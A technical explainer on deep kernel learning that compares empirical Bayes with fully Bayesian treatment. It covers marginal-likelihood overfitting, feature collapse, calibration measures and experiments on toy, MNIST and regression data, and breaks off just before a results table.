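# Empirical Bayes and fully Bayesian deep kernel learning: overfitting and uncertainty on new inputs

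## Deep kernels and the two ways to set their parameters

Deep kernel learning (DKL) is a machine-learning method that joins a neural network to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar for each prediction. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a description of a molecule, into a short list of numbers called features, and the Gaussian process predicts from those features. Researchers developed the method between 2007 and 2016, hoping to combine the flexible features of neural networks with the reliable error bars of Gaussian processes.

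Training sets the network's weights, which may number in the hundreds of thousands. The usual procedure searches for the single best setting. An alternative, which takes more computation, averages the predictions of many settings, weighting each by its probability given the data. The choice matters a good deal when data are scarce, because a single setting can fit the training data too closely and then greatly underestimate the uncertainty at inputs unlike those in the training data.

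### Gaussian process regression

A regression problem consists of $N$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and $N$ measured targets, collected in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. The model treats each target as the value of an unknown function plus noise:

$$y_n = f(x_n) + \epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2).$$

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions $f$ in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Before any data arrive this distribution is the prior. It usually has mean zero, so all its character comes from the kernel $k(x,x')$, the function that gives the covariance of the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

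$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ controls how far the function values tend to be from zero. The lengthscale $\ell$ controls how far apart two inputs must be for their function values to be nearly uncorrelated.

Let $K$ be the $N\times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs. Conditioning the prior on the data gives a Gaussian prediction for $f(x_*)$ with mean and variance

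$$\mu_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

To predict a new noisy measurement, one adds $\sigma_n^2$ to the variance. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) is the standard textbook.

The mean is a weighted sum of the training targets. The variance is the prior variance minus a reduction that reflects how much information the training points provide about $f(x_*)$. For a given kernel and noise level, the variance depends only on the locations of the inputs, not on the targets $\mathbf{y}$. For example, with one training point, $\sigma_f^2=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.01$, the variance is $1-\rho^2/1.01$, where $\rho$ is the kernel's correlation between the training point and the new input. The standard deviation is 1 at $\rho=0$ and 0.17 at $\rho=0.99$. A kernel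 that wrongly sets the correlation to 0.99 therefore produces a narrow error bar that the evidence does not support.

### The deep kernel

A deep kernel is an ordinary kernel applied to the outputs of a neural network $g$ with weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\big(g_{\mathbf{w}}(x),\, g_{\mathbf{w}}(x')\big).$$

The result is still a valid kernel, so the formulas above still apply, but distance is now measured between the network's features instead of the raw inputs. This is useful because two photographs of faces at the same angle may differ in nearly every pixel and still have almost identical features. But if the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse, the GP assigns the unfamiliar input the familiar one's error bar.

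The idea dates from 2007. In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton estimated the angle of a rotated face from a small grey image. They first trained a network on 12,000 images without labels, so that its features captured the structure of the images. They then fitted a GP to 1,000 labelled images, and finally adjusted the network's weights using the labels. A GP on raw pixels had a root mean squared error (RMSE, the typical size of an error) of 16.33 degrees. The RMSE was 11.22 degrees with the pre-trained features and 6.42 degrees after the adjustment.

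Their network had 2.8 million parameters, which they justified by pointing out that each training image supplied hundreds of pixel values to model, rather than a single label. The labels only had to refine features that already existed. Later versions of the method mostly dropped this protection against overfitting.

Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression*, dropped the unsupervised stage and trained the network and GP together on the labels alone. Their networks were tiny. The one they used to fit a step function from 100 points had six hidden units and two outputs, with 26 weights and biases in total. The model's test RMSE was 0.02, compared with 0.58 for a GP with the squared exponential kernel. Even with so few parameters, the model sometimes misplaced the jump slightly where training points were sparse. They attributed this to overfitting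 of the network and warned that the model is prone to overfitting when it has more parameters than data points. They wrote that one would ideally average over the possible positions of the jump, but the integral has no closed form.

The name "deep kernel learning" comes from *Deep Kernel Learning* (2015), in which Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues made the method fast enough for two million data points and used far larger networks. The smallest of their 16 regression datasets has 2,565 points with 128 input variables each. The network they list for it has about 655,000 weights and biases, or about 255 per data point. They nevertheless held that the GP's training objective calibrates the model's complexity automatically, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation".

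On all 16 datasets, the deep kernel matched or beat a plain network of the same architecture in RMSE. Wilson and colleagues first trained the network on squared error, then fitted a GP to its outputs, and only then trained everything jointly. RMSE takes no account of error bars, and they examined the predictive distribution only in a plot of a step function, judged by eye. The experiments therefore show good predictions but leave the claim about calibrated complexity largely untested for uncertainty.

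A year later, *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2016), from the same group, extended the method to classification and to training on small batches of data. Its tests included an airline-delay dataset of six million points. This version, SVDKL, needs an approximation, discussed below.

### The marginal likelihood and its two terms

The objective on which that claim rests is the marginal likelihood: the probability density the model gives the observed targets after averaging over all functions the GP allows. Write $\theta$ for the hyperparameters, meaning everything that fixes the kernel and the noise level. In an ordinary GP that is a handful of numbers. In DKL it includes all the network's weights. With $A_\theta = K_\theta + \sigma_n^2 I$, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

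$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid X,\theta) = \underbrace{-\tfrac12\, \mathbf{y}^\top A_\theta^{-1}\mathbf{y}}_{\text{data fit}}\; \underbrace{-\,\tfrac12 \log\lvert A_\theta\rvert}_{\text{complexity}}\; -\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

For targets drawn from the prior with noise added, the data-fit term averages $-N/2$. It falls far below that when the targets are too large for the signal variance, or when they differ sharply at inputs that the kernel treats as highly correlated. It comes near zero only when the targets are unusually small. The determinant $\lvert A_\theta\rvert$ grows with the range of target vectors over which the model spreads its probability. A kernel that allows almost any target vector spreads its probability thinly, and the complexity term lowers its marginal likelihood as a result. This is why Rasmussen (2022) writes in the lecture slides *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*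 that "Occam's Razor is automatic".

An example with two data points shows the trade-off. Let $\sigma_f^2=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.1$, and compare a kernel that treats the two inputs as unrelated with one that treats them as identical. Switching from the first kernel to the second raises the complexity term from −0.10 to +0.78, whatever the targets are. If both targets equal 1, the data-fit term also improves, from −0.91 to −0.48. If the targets are 1 and −1, it falls from −0.91 to −10. Correlation between inputs always improves the complexity term through the determinant, and only pairs of points whose targets disagree counteract this.

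A single lengthscale limits overfitting because increasing it correlates all pairs of points more strongly, including those whose targets disagree. A large network can move the features of each training point almost independently, so it can separate the few points that have to differ and push all the others together, whether or not the true function justifies it. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) attributes the method's overfitting to this freedom, partly by proving that the data-fit term takes the same value at the optimum for every kernel with a learnable signal variance.

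The check is also imperfect in ordinary GPs. *Over-Fitting in Model Selection with Gaussian Process Regression* compared kernels on several high-dimensional datasets and found that a squared exponential kernel with a separate lengthscale for every input variable had the best marginal likelihood but clearly not the best test error. According to the blog post *Rasmussen and Williams never said that Gaussian processes resolve the problem* (2018), Bayesian inference avoids overfitting by design if one judges it on average over the prior. Someone who uses the data to pick a prior from a family with 655,000 dimensions is far from meeting that condition.

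The inventors of DKL have since softened their position. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) dispute the mechanism that Ober and colleagues propose, but they agree that the marginal likelihood can be misaligned with performance on new data. They name missing uncertainty as one cause.

### One setting or an average over settings

Empirical Bayes, or type-II maximum likelihood, chooses the hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood and predicts as if they were known:

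$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\, \log p(\mathbf{y}\mid X,\theta), \qquad p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) \approx p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D},\hat\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the training data. A fully Bayesian treatment puts a prior $p(\theta)$ on the hyperparameters, weights included, and averages over their posterior:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D},\theta)\, p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\, d\theta, \qquad p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathbf{y}\mid X,\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

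Both procedures average over functions. They differ only in what happens to $\theta$.

The choice between the two approaches predates deep kernels. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) credit the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to David MacKay and Radford Neal, who each represented one of the approaches in the 1990s. MacKay's evidence framework maximised the marginal likelihood over hyperparameters. Neal sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a gradient-based sampler, and extended this approach to GPs in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification*.

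MacKay's approach differs from DKL's training method in which parameters it optimises. *Hyperparameters* showed that optimising a regularisation constant reduces predictive accuracy very little if the constant's posterior has one sharp peak and the predictions barely change across the width of that peak. Data that determine as few as three parameters are often enough. But MacKay integrated over the network's weights. He recommended integrating over as many variables as possible and maximising over the few that remain, which were usually the hyperparameters. DKL uses the same formula but maximises over many parameters, including the network's weights.

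MacKay also explained that maximising over many variables is risky because the highest peak can represent hardly any of the settings that the data allow. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, 90% of the mass of a standard Gaussian lies in a shell of radius 31.6 and thickness 2.8. The density at the centre is about $10^{217}$ times higher than in the shell, but almost none of the probability is near the centre.

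What a single setting leaves out follows from the law of total variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid\mathcal{D},\theta)\big]}_{\text{average error bar}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_*\mid\mathcal{D},\theta]\big)}_{\text{disagreement between settings}}.$$

Suppose two settings are equally probable given the data. One predicts 1 and the other 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average variance is $0.5^2=0.25$ and the disagreement between the predictions adds 1, so the combined prediction has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 0.5 for either setting alone. If an optimiser picks the first setting, its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98. Under the combined prediction, the probability that this interval contains the target is about 49%.

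The missing term is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data rather than measurement noise. A GP already includes some of this uncertainty in $s_*^2$, but only by assuming that its kernel is right. Different settings usually make similar predictions near the training points, because any setting with appreciable posterior probability has to fit them. Farther away they need not agree, so the shortfall tends to appear at new inputs. The identity doesn't determine the size of the effect. If the posterior is narrow, the second term vanishes and MacKay's approximation is fine. A single setting with unusually wide error bars could also give a larger variance than averaging over the posterior does.

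Averaging requires a prior over the weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe the choice of that prior as under-examined. It also requires one pass through the network for every sampled setting of the weights, while empirical Bayes requires one in total. Wilson and colleagues accept that a fully Bayesian treatment could help DKL but call it computationally demanding, particularly because the exact marginal likelihood does not split into a sum over data points and so is poorly suited to small batches.

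### Inducing points and the ELBO

Even without averaging, exact GP training is slow: solving with the matrix $A_\theta$ takes a number of operations proportional to $N^3$. And in classification, where the noise is not Gaussian, the marginal likelihood has no closed form. The common remedy for both is to summarise the function by its values $\mathbf{u}$ at $M$ inducing points, with $M$ much smaller than $N$; in a deep kernel these points can sit in feature space. One gives $\mathbf{u}$ an adjustable Gaussian distribution $q(\mathbf{u})$ and maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO),

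$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n\mid f(x_n))\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf{u})\,\Vert\,p(\mathbf{u})\big) \;\le\; \log p(\mathbf{y}\mid X,\theta),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. The first part is a sum over data points, so a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The bound has to be tight to be a good substitute. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, fitted a one-dimensional example for which the exact marginal likelihood selects a lengthscale of 0.415. With ten inducing points the ELBO selected 0.526, and with two it selected 1.100.

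The "variational" in SVDKL refers to the distribution $q$ over the function values at the inducing points. Each network weight still gets one optimised value, so SVDKL in its usual form is empirical Bayes with an approximate objective. Averaging over the weights requires an additional method, such as a second variational distribution or a sampler.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how well stated probabilities or intervals match how often they turn out right. Experiments on deep kernels mostly report it with one of three numbers, all computed on held-out data.

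Test log likelihood is the average log probability density that the model gives to the held-out targets. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, one target $y$ contributes

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

A higher score is better, and confident errors lower it sharply. Suppose the true value in the two-setting example is 3. The setting that predicted 3 scores −0.23, the one that predicted 1 scores −8.23, and the average of the two distributions scores −0.92. Averaging therefore scores 0.69 lower than an optimiser that picks the right setting and 7.31 higher than one that picks the wrong setting. The drawback is that the score mixes accuracy with calibration, so a model with much better predictions can beat another even if its error bars are too narrow. A few extreme misses can also decide the whole comparison.

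For classifiers the usual figure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test cases into $B$ bins by the classifier's confidence in its chosen class and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \big\rvert,$$

with $n_b$ of the $n$ cases in bin $b$. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. On ten equally common classes, one that always names the same class with 10% confidence has an ECE of zero. The value also depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel.

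Coverage, the regression counterpart, is the share of held-out targets that fall inside the model's stated intervals. For 95% intervals, it should be about 95%. Coverage ignores width, so a model can reach the right figure by giving every input the same enormous interval, as long as 5% of targets still fall outside it. Overall coverage can also hide poor coverage on unfamiliar inputs, which is the concern with deep kernels. Suppose 90 of 100 test inputs resemble the training data, and their intervals are slightly too wide and contain all 90 targets. The other ten inputs are unfamiliar, and their intervals contain only five targets. Overall coverage is then 95%, even though coverage on the unfamiliar inputs is 50%.

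## Two hundred points in one dimension: how optimisation overfits

Ober and colleagues began with a dataset that Snelson and Ghahramani introduced in 2006. It has 200 points, each with one input and one noisy target. With only one input, a plot shows the whole fitted function, so overfitting is easy to see. An ordinary GP models such data well, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a neural network that the problem doesn't need and relying on the marginal likelihood to limit its complexity.

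### Three fits to the same data

The first model was a GP with a squared exponential kernel and three hyperparameters: the signal variance, the lengthscale and the noise variance. The second was a GP with a deep kernel. A network with layers of 100 and 50 rectified linear units (ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero) mapped the input to two features, and a squared exponential kernel with a separate lengthscale for each feature was applied to them. The network has 5,352 weights and biases, about 27 per data point, but is smaller than the one *Deep Kernel Learning* proposed for a dataset of this size. The third model used the same network with a linear output layer instead of the GP, and was trained to minimise the squared error.

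Ober and colleagues trained the second and third models in the same way, with 10,000 steps of the gradient method Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. Each step used all 200 points (full-batch training), and neither model had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The two models differ only in the last layer and the objective, so comparing them isolates the effect of the GP and its marginal likelihood.

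The ordinary GP gave a smooth curve with no sign of overfitting. The deep kernel gave a very jagged one that extrapolated wildly beyond the training inputs. The plain network overfitted a little, but less than the deep kernel. The ordinary GP had an advantage because the squared exponential kernel, as the 2021 paper notes, corresponds to the ground truth for this dataset. The plain network had no such advantage, so its better result is more surprising. Adding a Bayesian layer to the network made the fit worse.

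These judgements come from plots of one dataset, with no score on held-out points. A network trained on squared error also has no error bars of its own, so the comparison covers only the fitted curve, not calibration.

Training was also unstable. Across five random initialisations, the log marginal likelihood spiked repeatedly, and the runs often settled at different final values. The fitted functions also differed greatly between initialisations. Cutting the learning rate to 0.0001 helped only slightly. Someone who trains once therefore gets error bars from whichever optimum that run reached, and these don't account for the disagreement between runs. When Ober and colleagues sampled the weights with HMC on the same data, the problems disappeared, as discussed below.

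They also plotted the correlation that each fitted kernel gives between function values at a reference input and at every other input. For the ordinary GP, the correlation peaked at the reference input and fell away on both sides. For the deep kernel, it was close to 1 across the whole range, so under the fitted prior even function values at opposite ends of the data rise and fall almost together. Of two deep-kernel fits they compared, the one with stronger correlations had the higher marginal likelihood. On a subsample of the 200 points, the correlations were stronger still and the overfitting was substantially worse.

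### Why the data-fit term ends at −N/2

Ober and colleagues split the training curves into the two terms of the log marginal likelihood, data fit and complexity. The data-fit term levelled off at about −100 nats (units of natural logarithm) in each of the five runs, and most of the difference between the final marginal likelihoods came from the complexity term. They also gave a proof that explains why the data-fit term levels off at this value.

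Suppose the kernel has the form $k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\,\hat k(x,x')$ with a learnable signal variance $\sigma_f^2$, as nearly all kernels in use do. Write $\hat K$ for the matrix of $\hat k$ between training inputs, and express the noise variance as a multiple of the signal variance, $\sigma_n^2=\nu\sigma_f^2$. Then

$$A_\theta = K_\theta+\sigma_n^2 I = \sigma_f^2 B, \qquad B=\hat K+\nu I.$$

Multiplying an $N\times N$ matrix by $\sigma_f^2$ multiplies its determinant by $\sigma_f^{2N}$, so the log marginal likelihood becomes

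$$\log p(\mathbf y\mid X,\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\,\mathbf y^\top B^{-1}\mathbf y-\frac N2\log\sigma_f^2-\frac12\log|B|-\frac N2\log 2\pi.$$

Now hold $B$ fixed and differentiate with respect to $\sigma_f^2$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \sigma_f^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma_f^4}\,\mathbf y^\top B^{-1}\mathbf y-\frac{N}{2\sigma_f^2}.$$

Setting this to zero gives a single solution,

$$\hat\sigma_f^2=\frac1N\,\mathbf y^\top B^{-1}\mathbf y.$$

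It is a maximum, because the log marginal likelihood falls to minus infinity as $\sigma_f^2$ approaches either zero or infinity (unless every target is zero). Substituting it into the data-fit term gives

$$-\frac{1}{2\hat\sigma_f^2}\,\mathbf y^\top B^{-1}\mathbf y=-\frac N2.$$

At an optimum over all the hyperparameters, this derivative must be zero, whatever the rest of the kernel is. The data-fit term is therefore −100 for any such kernel fitted to 200 points. Similarly, if we fit the variance of a zero-mean Gaussian to a list of numbers by maximum likelihood and divide the numbers by the fitted standard deviation, their mean square is exactly 1, however well a Gaussian describes them.

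The formula for $\hat\sigma_f^2$ was not new. Moore, Chua and colleagues (2016), in *Fast methods for training Gaussian processes on large data sets*, had used it to remove one hyperparameter from the numerical search. Their objective, with the best signal variance already substituted, is

$$\max_{\sigma_f^2}\,\log p = -\frac N2\log\hat\sigma_f^2-\frac12\log|B|-\frac N2\,(1+\log 2\pi).$$

The last part is the same for every kernel, so any difference between two kernels trained on the same data lies in the first two parts, which together make up the complexity term.

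### Two points with a free signal variance

The earlier two-point example held the signal variance at 1. Letting the optimiser set it changes the arithmetic. Take $\nu=0.01$ and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two function values. The matrix $B$ has an eigenvalue $1.01+\rho$ in the direction $(1,1)$ and an eigenvalue $1.01-\rho$ in the direction $(1,-1)$. For targets $(1,1)$ the best signal variance is $1/(1.01+\rho)$, and the log marginal likelihood, leaving out the constant, is

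$$\frac12\log\frac{1.01+\rho}{1.01-\rho}.$$

This is 0 at $\rho=0$ and $\tfrac12\log 100=2.30$ at $\rho=0.99$, so correlating the points makes the observed targets ten times as probable. For targets $(1,-1)$ the fraction is inverted, and the same correlation lowers the value by 2.30 nats. The data-fit term equals −1 in every case.

| Targets | Correlation $\rho$ | Best signal variance | $-\log\hat\sigma_f^2$ | $-\tfrac12\log\lvert B\rvert$ | Sum |
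|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either pair | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| (1, −1) | 0.99 | 50 | −3.91 | 1.61 | −2.30 |

The determinant of $B$ improves by the same amount in both cases because it does not depend on the targets. The targets enter through the signal variance. With a correlation of 0.99, the kernel can fit a difference of 2 between the targets only if the signal variance rises to 50. The average of the two targets then has a standard deviation of about 7 under the model, so most of the probability goes to averages far from the observed value of 0.

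So the "complexity" term still measures fit. Wilson and colleagues make this the central point of their 2025 reply. They point out that the optimal signal variance depends on the kernel and the targets, so substituting it into the objective brings back a data-fit term inside the "complexity" term.

### Correlations chosen after seeing the targets

Suppose each of the two targets is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, independently of the inputs. A kernel with its correlation fixed in advance at 0.99 gains 2.30 nats when the targets agree and loses 2.30 when they differ, so its average gain is zero. An optimiser that chooses between correlations of 0 and 0.99 after seeing the targets picks 0.99 when they agree and 0 when they differ. This raises the log marginal likelihood by 1.15 nats on average, even though the inputs carry no information about the targets.

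Less extreme targets lead to intermediate choices. For targets $y_1$ and $y_2$ the best correlation is

$$\rho = 1.01\times\frac{2y_1y_2}{y_1^2+y_2^2}$$

whenever this lies between 0 and 1. For targets of 1 and 0.5 it is 0.81. The optimiser is estimating a correlation from a single pair of numbers.

With 200 points there are 19,900 pairs. If the targets are coin flips, 100 of each kind, a flexible enough network can send every input labelled +1 to one place in feature space and every input labelled −1 to another place far away. The correlation is then 1 within each group and 0 between them. With $\nu$ still at 0.01, the log marginal likelihood is 912 nats higher than for a kernel with no correlations. A new input that lands on one of the two places gets a prediction very close to +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and half the time this prediction is wrong by 200 standard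 deviations. Gradient descent may not find weights this bad, but the objective favours them when the kernel can sort the training points by their targets.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, explain why Occam's razor does not prevent overfitting here. A model that can generate almost nothing except the observed dataset counts as extremely simple, because it spreads its probability over very few datasets. It therefore has a high marginal likelihood, but it generalises poorly. The razor works for priors chosen before seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues also consider the limiting case of optimising the whole covariance matrix directly, with no kernel to constrain it. The solution is the empirical covariance $\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top$, in which every pair of nonzero targets has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. A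 later section covers the theory of such rank-one kernels.

The fitted curve was jagged even though the correlation plots show correlations near 1 between function values. This is possible because the difference between two function values has prior variance $2\sigma_f^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation and $\sigma_f^2$ is the signal variance. With $\rho=0.999$ and $\sigma_f^2=500$, that variance is 1. If the signal variance grows while the features move closer together, so that the variance of the differences stays moderate, the squared exponential kernel approaches the kernel of a constant plus a linear function of the two features. The GP is then uncertain about only three coefficients, and the shape of the curve comes from the network, which has no uncertainty in its weights. Correlation plots alone cannot show whether the fits to the 200 points had reached this regime, because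 it also depends on the signal variance.

Ober later named feature collapse as one way a network can produce such correlations, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) links feature collapse to overconfident predictions on new data. Ober adds that ordinary weight decay does little to prevent it. The kernel depends on the features only through distances divided by lengthscales, so if weight decay halves all the features, the optimiser can halve the lengthscales and recover the same kernel.

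### Five thousand handwritten digits

The proposition covers regression with Gaussian noise. To see whether classification behaves similarly, Ober and colleagues trained on the first 5,000 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested on the usual 10,000. They used a deliberately large network with about 1.6 million parameters, or 320 per training image. Its hidden layers had 1,000, 500, 500, 100, 100, 50, 50 and 10 units.

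All three models started from the same network, already trained as an ordinary classifier for 96,000 steps. The first continued that training. The second, a deep kernel, fitted the GP's parameters for 9,600 steps and then trained the GP and network jointly for another 86,400. The third fitted a GP to the network's features without changing the network. Every gradient used all 5,000 images, and the GPs had as many inducing points as images to keep the error of the variational approximation small.

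The ordinary network reached a loss near zero without losing test accuracy. The jointly trained deep kernel also reached a low loss, but it overfitted significantly. The GP on fixed features ended with the highest loss, did not overfit, and had the best test accuracy by a small margin. The ordinary network minimises a different loss, so its value is not comparable with the others. Both GP models are trained on the ELBO, and the one with the worse ELBO was more accurate on new images. One possible objection to the 200-point experiment is that its deep kernels had no separate pre-training stage. Here the network began from good features, and joint training still caused overfitting.

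The explanation runs through the KL term of the ELBO. Let $q(\mathbf u)$ have mean $\mathbf m$ and covariance $S$, and let $K_Z$ be the kernel matrix of the $M$ inducing points. For one output,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\tfrac12\Big[\mathbf m^\top K_Z^{-1}\mathbf m+\operatorname{tr}(K_Z^{-1}S)-M+\log|K_Z|-\log|S|\Big].$$

The first term has the form of the data-fit term in regression, with the model's own function values in place of the targets. The term $\tfrac12\log|K_Z|$ corresponds to the complexity term, and correlating the inducing points makes it smaller.

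The parallel is close in one special case, when the inducing points coincide with the training features. The expected log likelihood then depends only on $q$, so the signal variance appears only in the KL term. Differentiating as before shows that at the optimum the first two terms of the KL add up to $M$ and cancel the $-M$, leaving $\tfrac12(\log|K_Z|-\log|S|)$. In classification, however, $S$ is also adjustable and can shrink along with $K_Z$, so the outcome does not depend on the determinant of $K_Z$ alone.

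The digits are easy to tell apart, so the data-fit term of the objective soon approaches its best possible value of zero. An ordinary classifier would be nearly finished training at that point, because its loss could barely fall further. But the ELBO also contains a KL term, which the optimiser can keep reducing by moving features and correlating points long after the labels have stopped being a useful guide.

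### Why three or four hyperparameters are largely safe

An ordinary GP with a squared exponential kernel optimises the same marginal likelihood, and the same proposition applies. But its single lengthscale sets all 19,900 pairwise correlations in the 200-point dataset at once, whereas the coin-flip trick requires adjusting them separately.

A second argument, which Lotfi and colleagues draw from PAC-Bayes theory, is based on the number of settings the optimiser can choose from. The theory bounds a model's error on new data by its training error plus a penalty that grows with the divergence between posterior and prior. The bound holds for a prior chosen before seeing the data. If one picks the best of $k$ priors afterwards, keeping the same guarantee requires the equivalent of adding $\log k$ to the divergence. As a rough illustration, suppose each hyperparameter can take 100 values. Choosing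 three of them adds $3\log 100$, about 14 nats. The deep kernel for the 200 points has 5,356 hyperparameters, including its signal variance, noise variance and two lengthscales, and choosing them adds about 25,000 nats, so its guarantee is much weaker. If the hyperparameters vary continuously, the guarantee disappears altogether, even with three. A weak guarantee is not evidence that a particular model overfits.

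Small datasets can bias the estimated lengthscale even in an ordinary GP. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 datasets from a GP with a lengthscale of 4 and estimated the lengthscale by maximising the marginal likelihood. The estimates were too long on average, particularly with fewer than 20 points, and the bias vanished as the data increased. They trace the bias to the degenerate solution for an unconstrained covariance matrix, because a longer lengthscale moves the kernel towards that solution. Ober and colleagues also describe too much correlation, but an ordinary GP with too long a lengthscale gives a function that is too smooth, whereas a deep kernel can have excessive correlations and still give a jagged function.

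*DTI-GP* (2025), a model that predicts interactions between drugs and proteins, is designed around the view that maximum likelihood is unproblematic for a handful of kernel parameters but can harm generalisation when a heavily overparameterised network defines the kernel. It therefore takes molecular fingerprints and protein features from existing software, so less has to be learned through the GP's training objective.

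### Where the proof stops short

The proposition holds for both the ordinary kernel, which fitted the 200 points well, and the deep kernel, which fitted them badly, so it cannot explain the difference on its own. Wilson and colleagues argue that if the determinant of $B$ dominated the objective, every GP with a squared exponential kernel would learn an enormous lengthscale and produce almost straight fits, which is not what happens. They say that treating the optimal signal variance as if it were fixed is a key oversight.

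Ober and colleagues did write that there is little freedom to reduce the signal variance, because doing so would compromise the data fit. But they did not carry this dependence through the algebra, and the reply is right about the algebra. The reply is less effective against the claim about flexible kernels. The straight-line argument relies on a single lengthscale, which raises the signal variance whenever it correlates points whose target values differ. A kernel that can separate exactly those points gets the better determinant and keeps the signal variance low, as in the coin-flip example. Whether a given network does this in training is an empirical question, and Wilson and colleagues are entitled to say that the formula doesn't settle it.

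A proof that overfitting must occur would also have to show that gradient descent finds the harmful settings and that the correlations it learns are wrong. The first is far from obvious when training is as unstable as it was here. Ober and colleagues report that the instability often left runs at a lower marginal likelihood than the model could reach. The second depends on the true function. If it took one value in one region and another value elsewhere, a kernel that put the inputs into two groups would be a good kernel. The marginal likelihood of the training targets cannot fully distinguish that case from the coin flips, because the groups match the targets perfectly in both.

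The proof also requires both variances to be free, because it rescales the signal and the noise together. If the noise variance is fixed, or the optimiser reaches a lower limit on it, the data-fit term can settle at a value other than $-N/2$.

Maximising the marginal likelihood can also cause overfitting without over-correlation. Lotfi and colleagues gave a GP an ordinary squared exponential kernel and used a small neural network as its mean function, training the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. The mean does not appear in the determinant, so the complexity term did not directly influence those weights. The model still overfitted and made poor, overconfident predictions outside the range of the training data. Like the deep kernel, it uses a network fitted to the targets with no allowance for uncertainty about its weights.

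The evidence that over-correlation causes the overfitting on the 200 points consists of the correlation plots, the ranking of a few fits by marginal likelihood, and the stronger correlations on the subsample. These results agree, but they come from a handful of runs on one small problem. Later papers often treat the matter as settled. *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists the tendency to over-correlate features among the method's drawbacks, and *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) cites Ober and colleagues for the risk that the additional hyperparameters bring. Such citations add no evidence about the mechanism. The glaucoma paper also names two remedies, additional regularisation and training on small batches, neither of which was used in the 200-point experiment.

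## Regression tables, faces and CIFAR-10: why small batches hide the problem

Many published applications of deep kernels work well, even though deep kernels badly overfit the 200 points. Ober and colleagues studied real datasets to find out why, and they attribute the difference to batch size, the number of randomly chosen examples used for each gradient step. Most people who train neural networks use batches of around a hundred examples, whereas the 200-point experiment used all the data at every step.

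### Five regression datasets

The first test used five standard regression datasets: Boston (house prices), Energy (building heating loads), Kin40K (a simulated robot arm), Power (power plant output) and Protein (protein structures). The datasets range from about 500 to about 46,000 points. Ober and colleagues split each one at random 20 times, training on 90% and testing on the rest. They scaled the targets to unit variance, so always predicting the mean gives an RMSE of about 1.

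They compared an ordinary GP, a plain network and a deep kernel with, as before, the same depth as the network. They trained the network and the deep kernel once with full batches and once with batches of 32 or 100. For Boston and Energy, the network had two hidden layers of 50 units. For the other three datasets, it had layers of 1,000, 500 and 50 units, or about 530,000 weights, which is between 13 and 62 per training point. All the deep models had a small weight decay.

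The table gives the training objective per data point and the test log likelihood. Higher is better for both.

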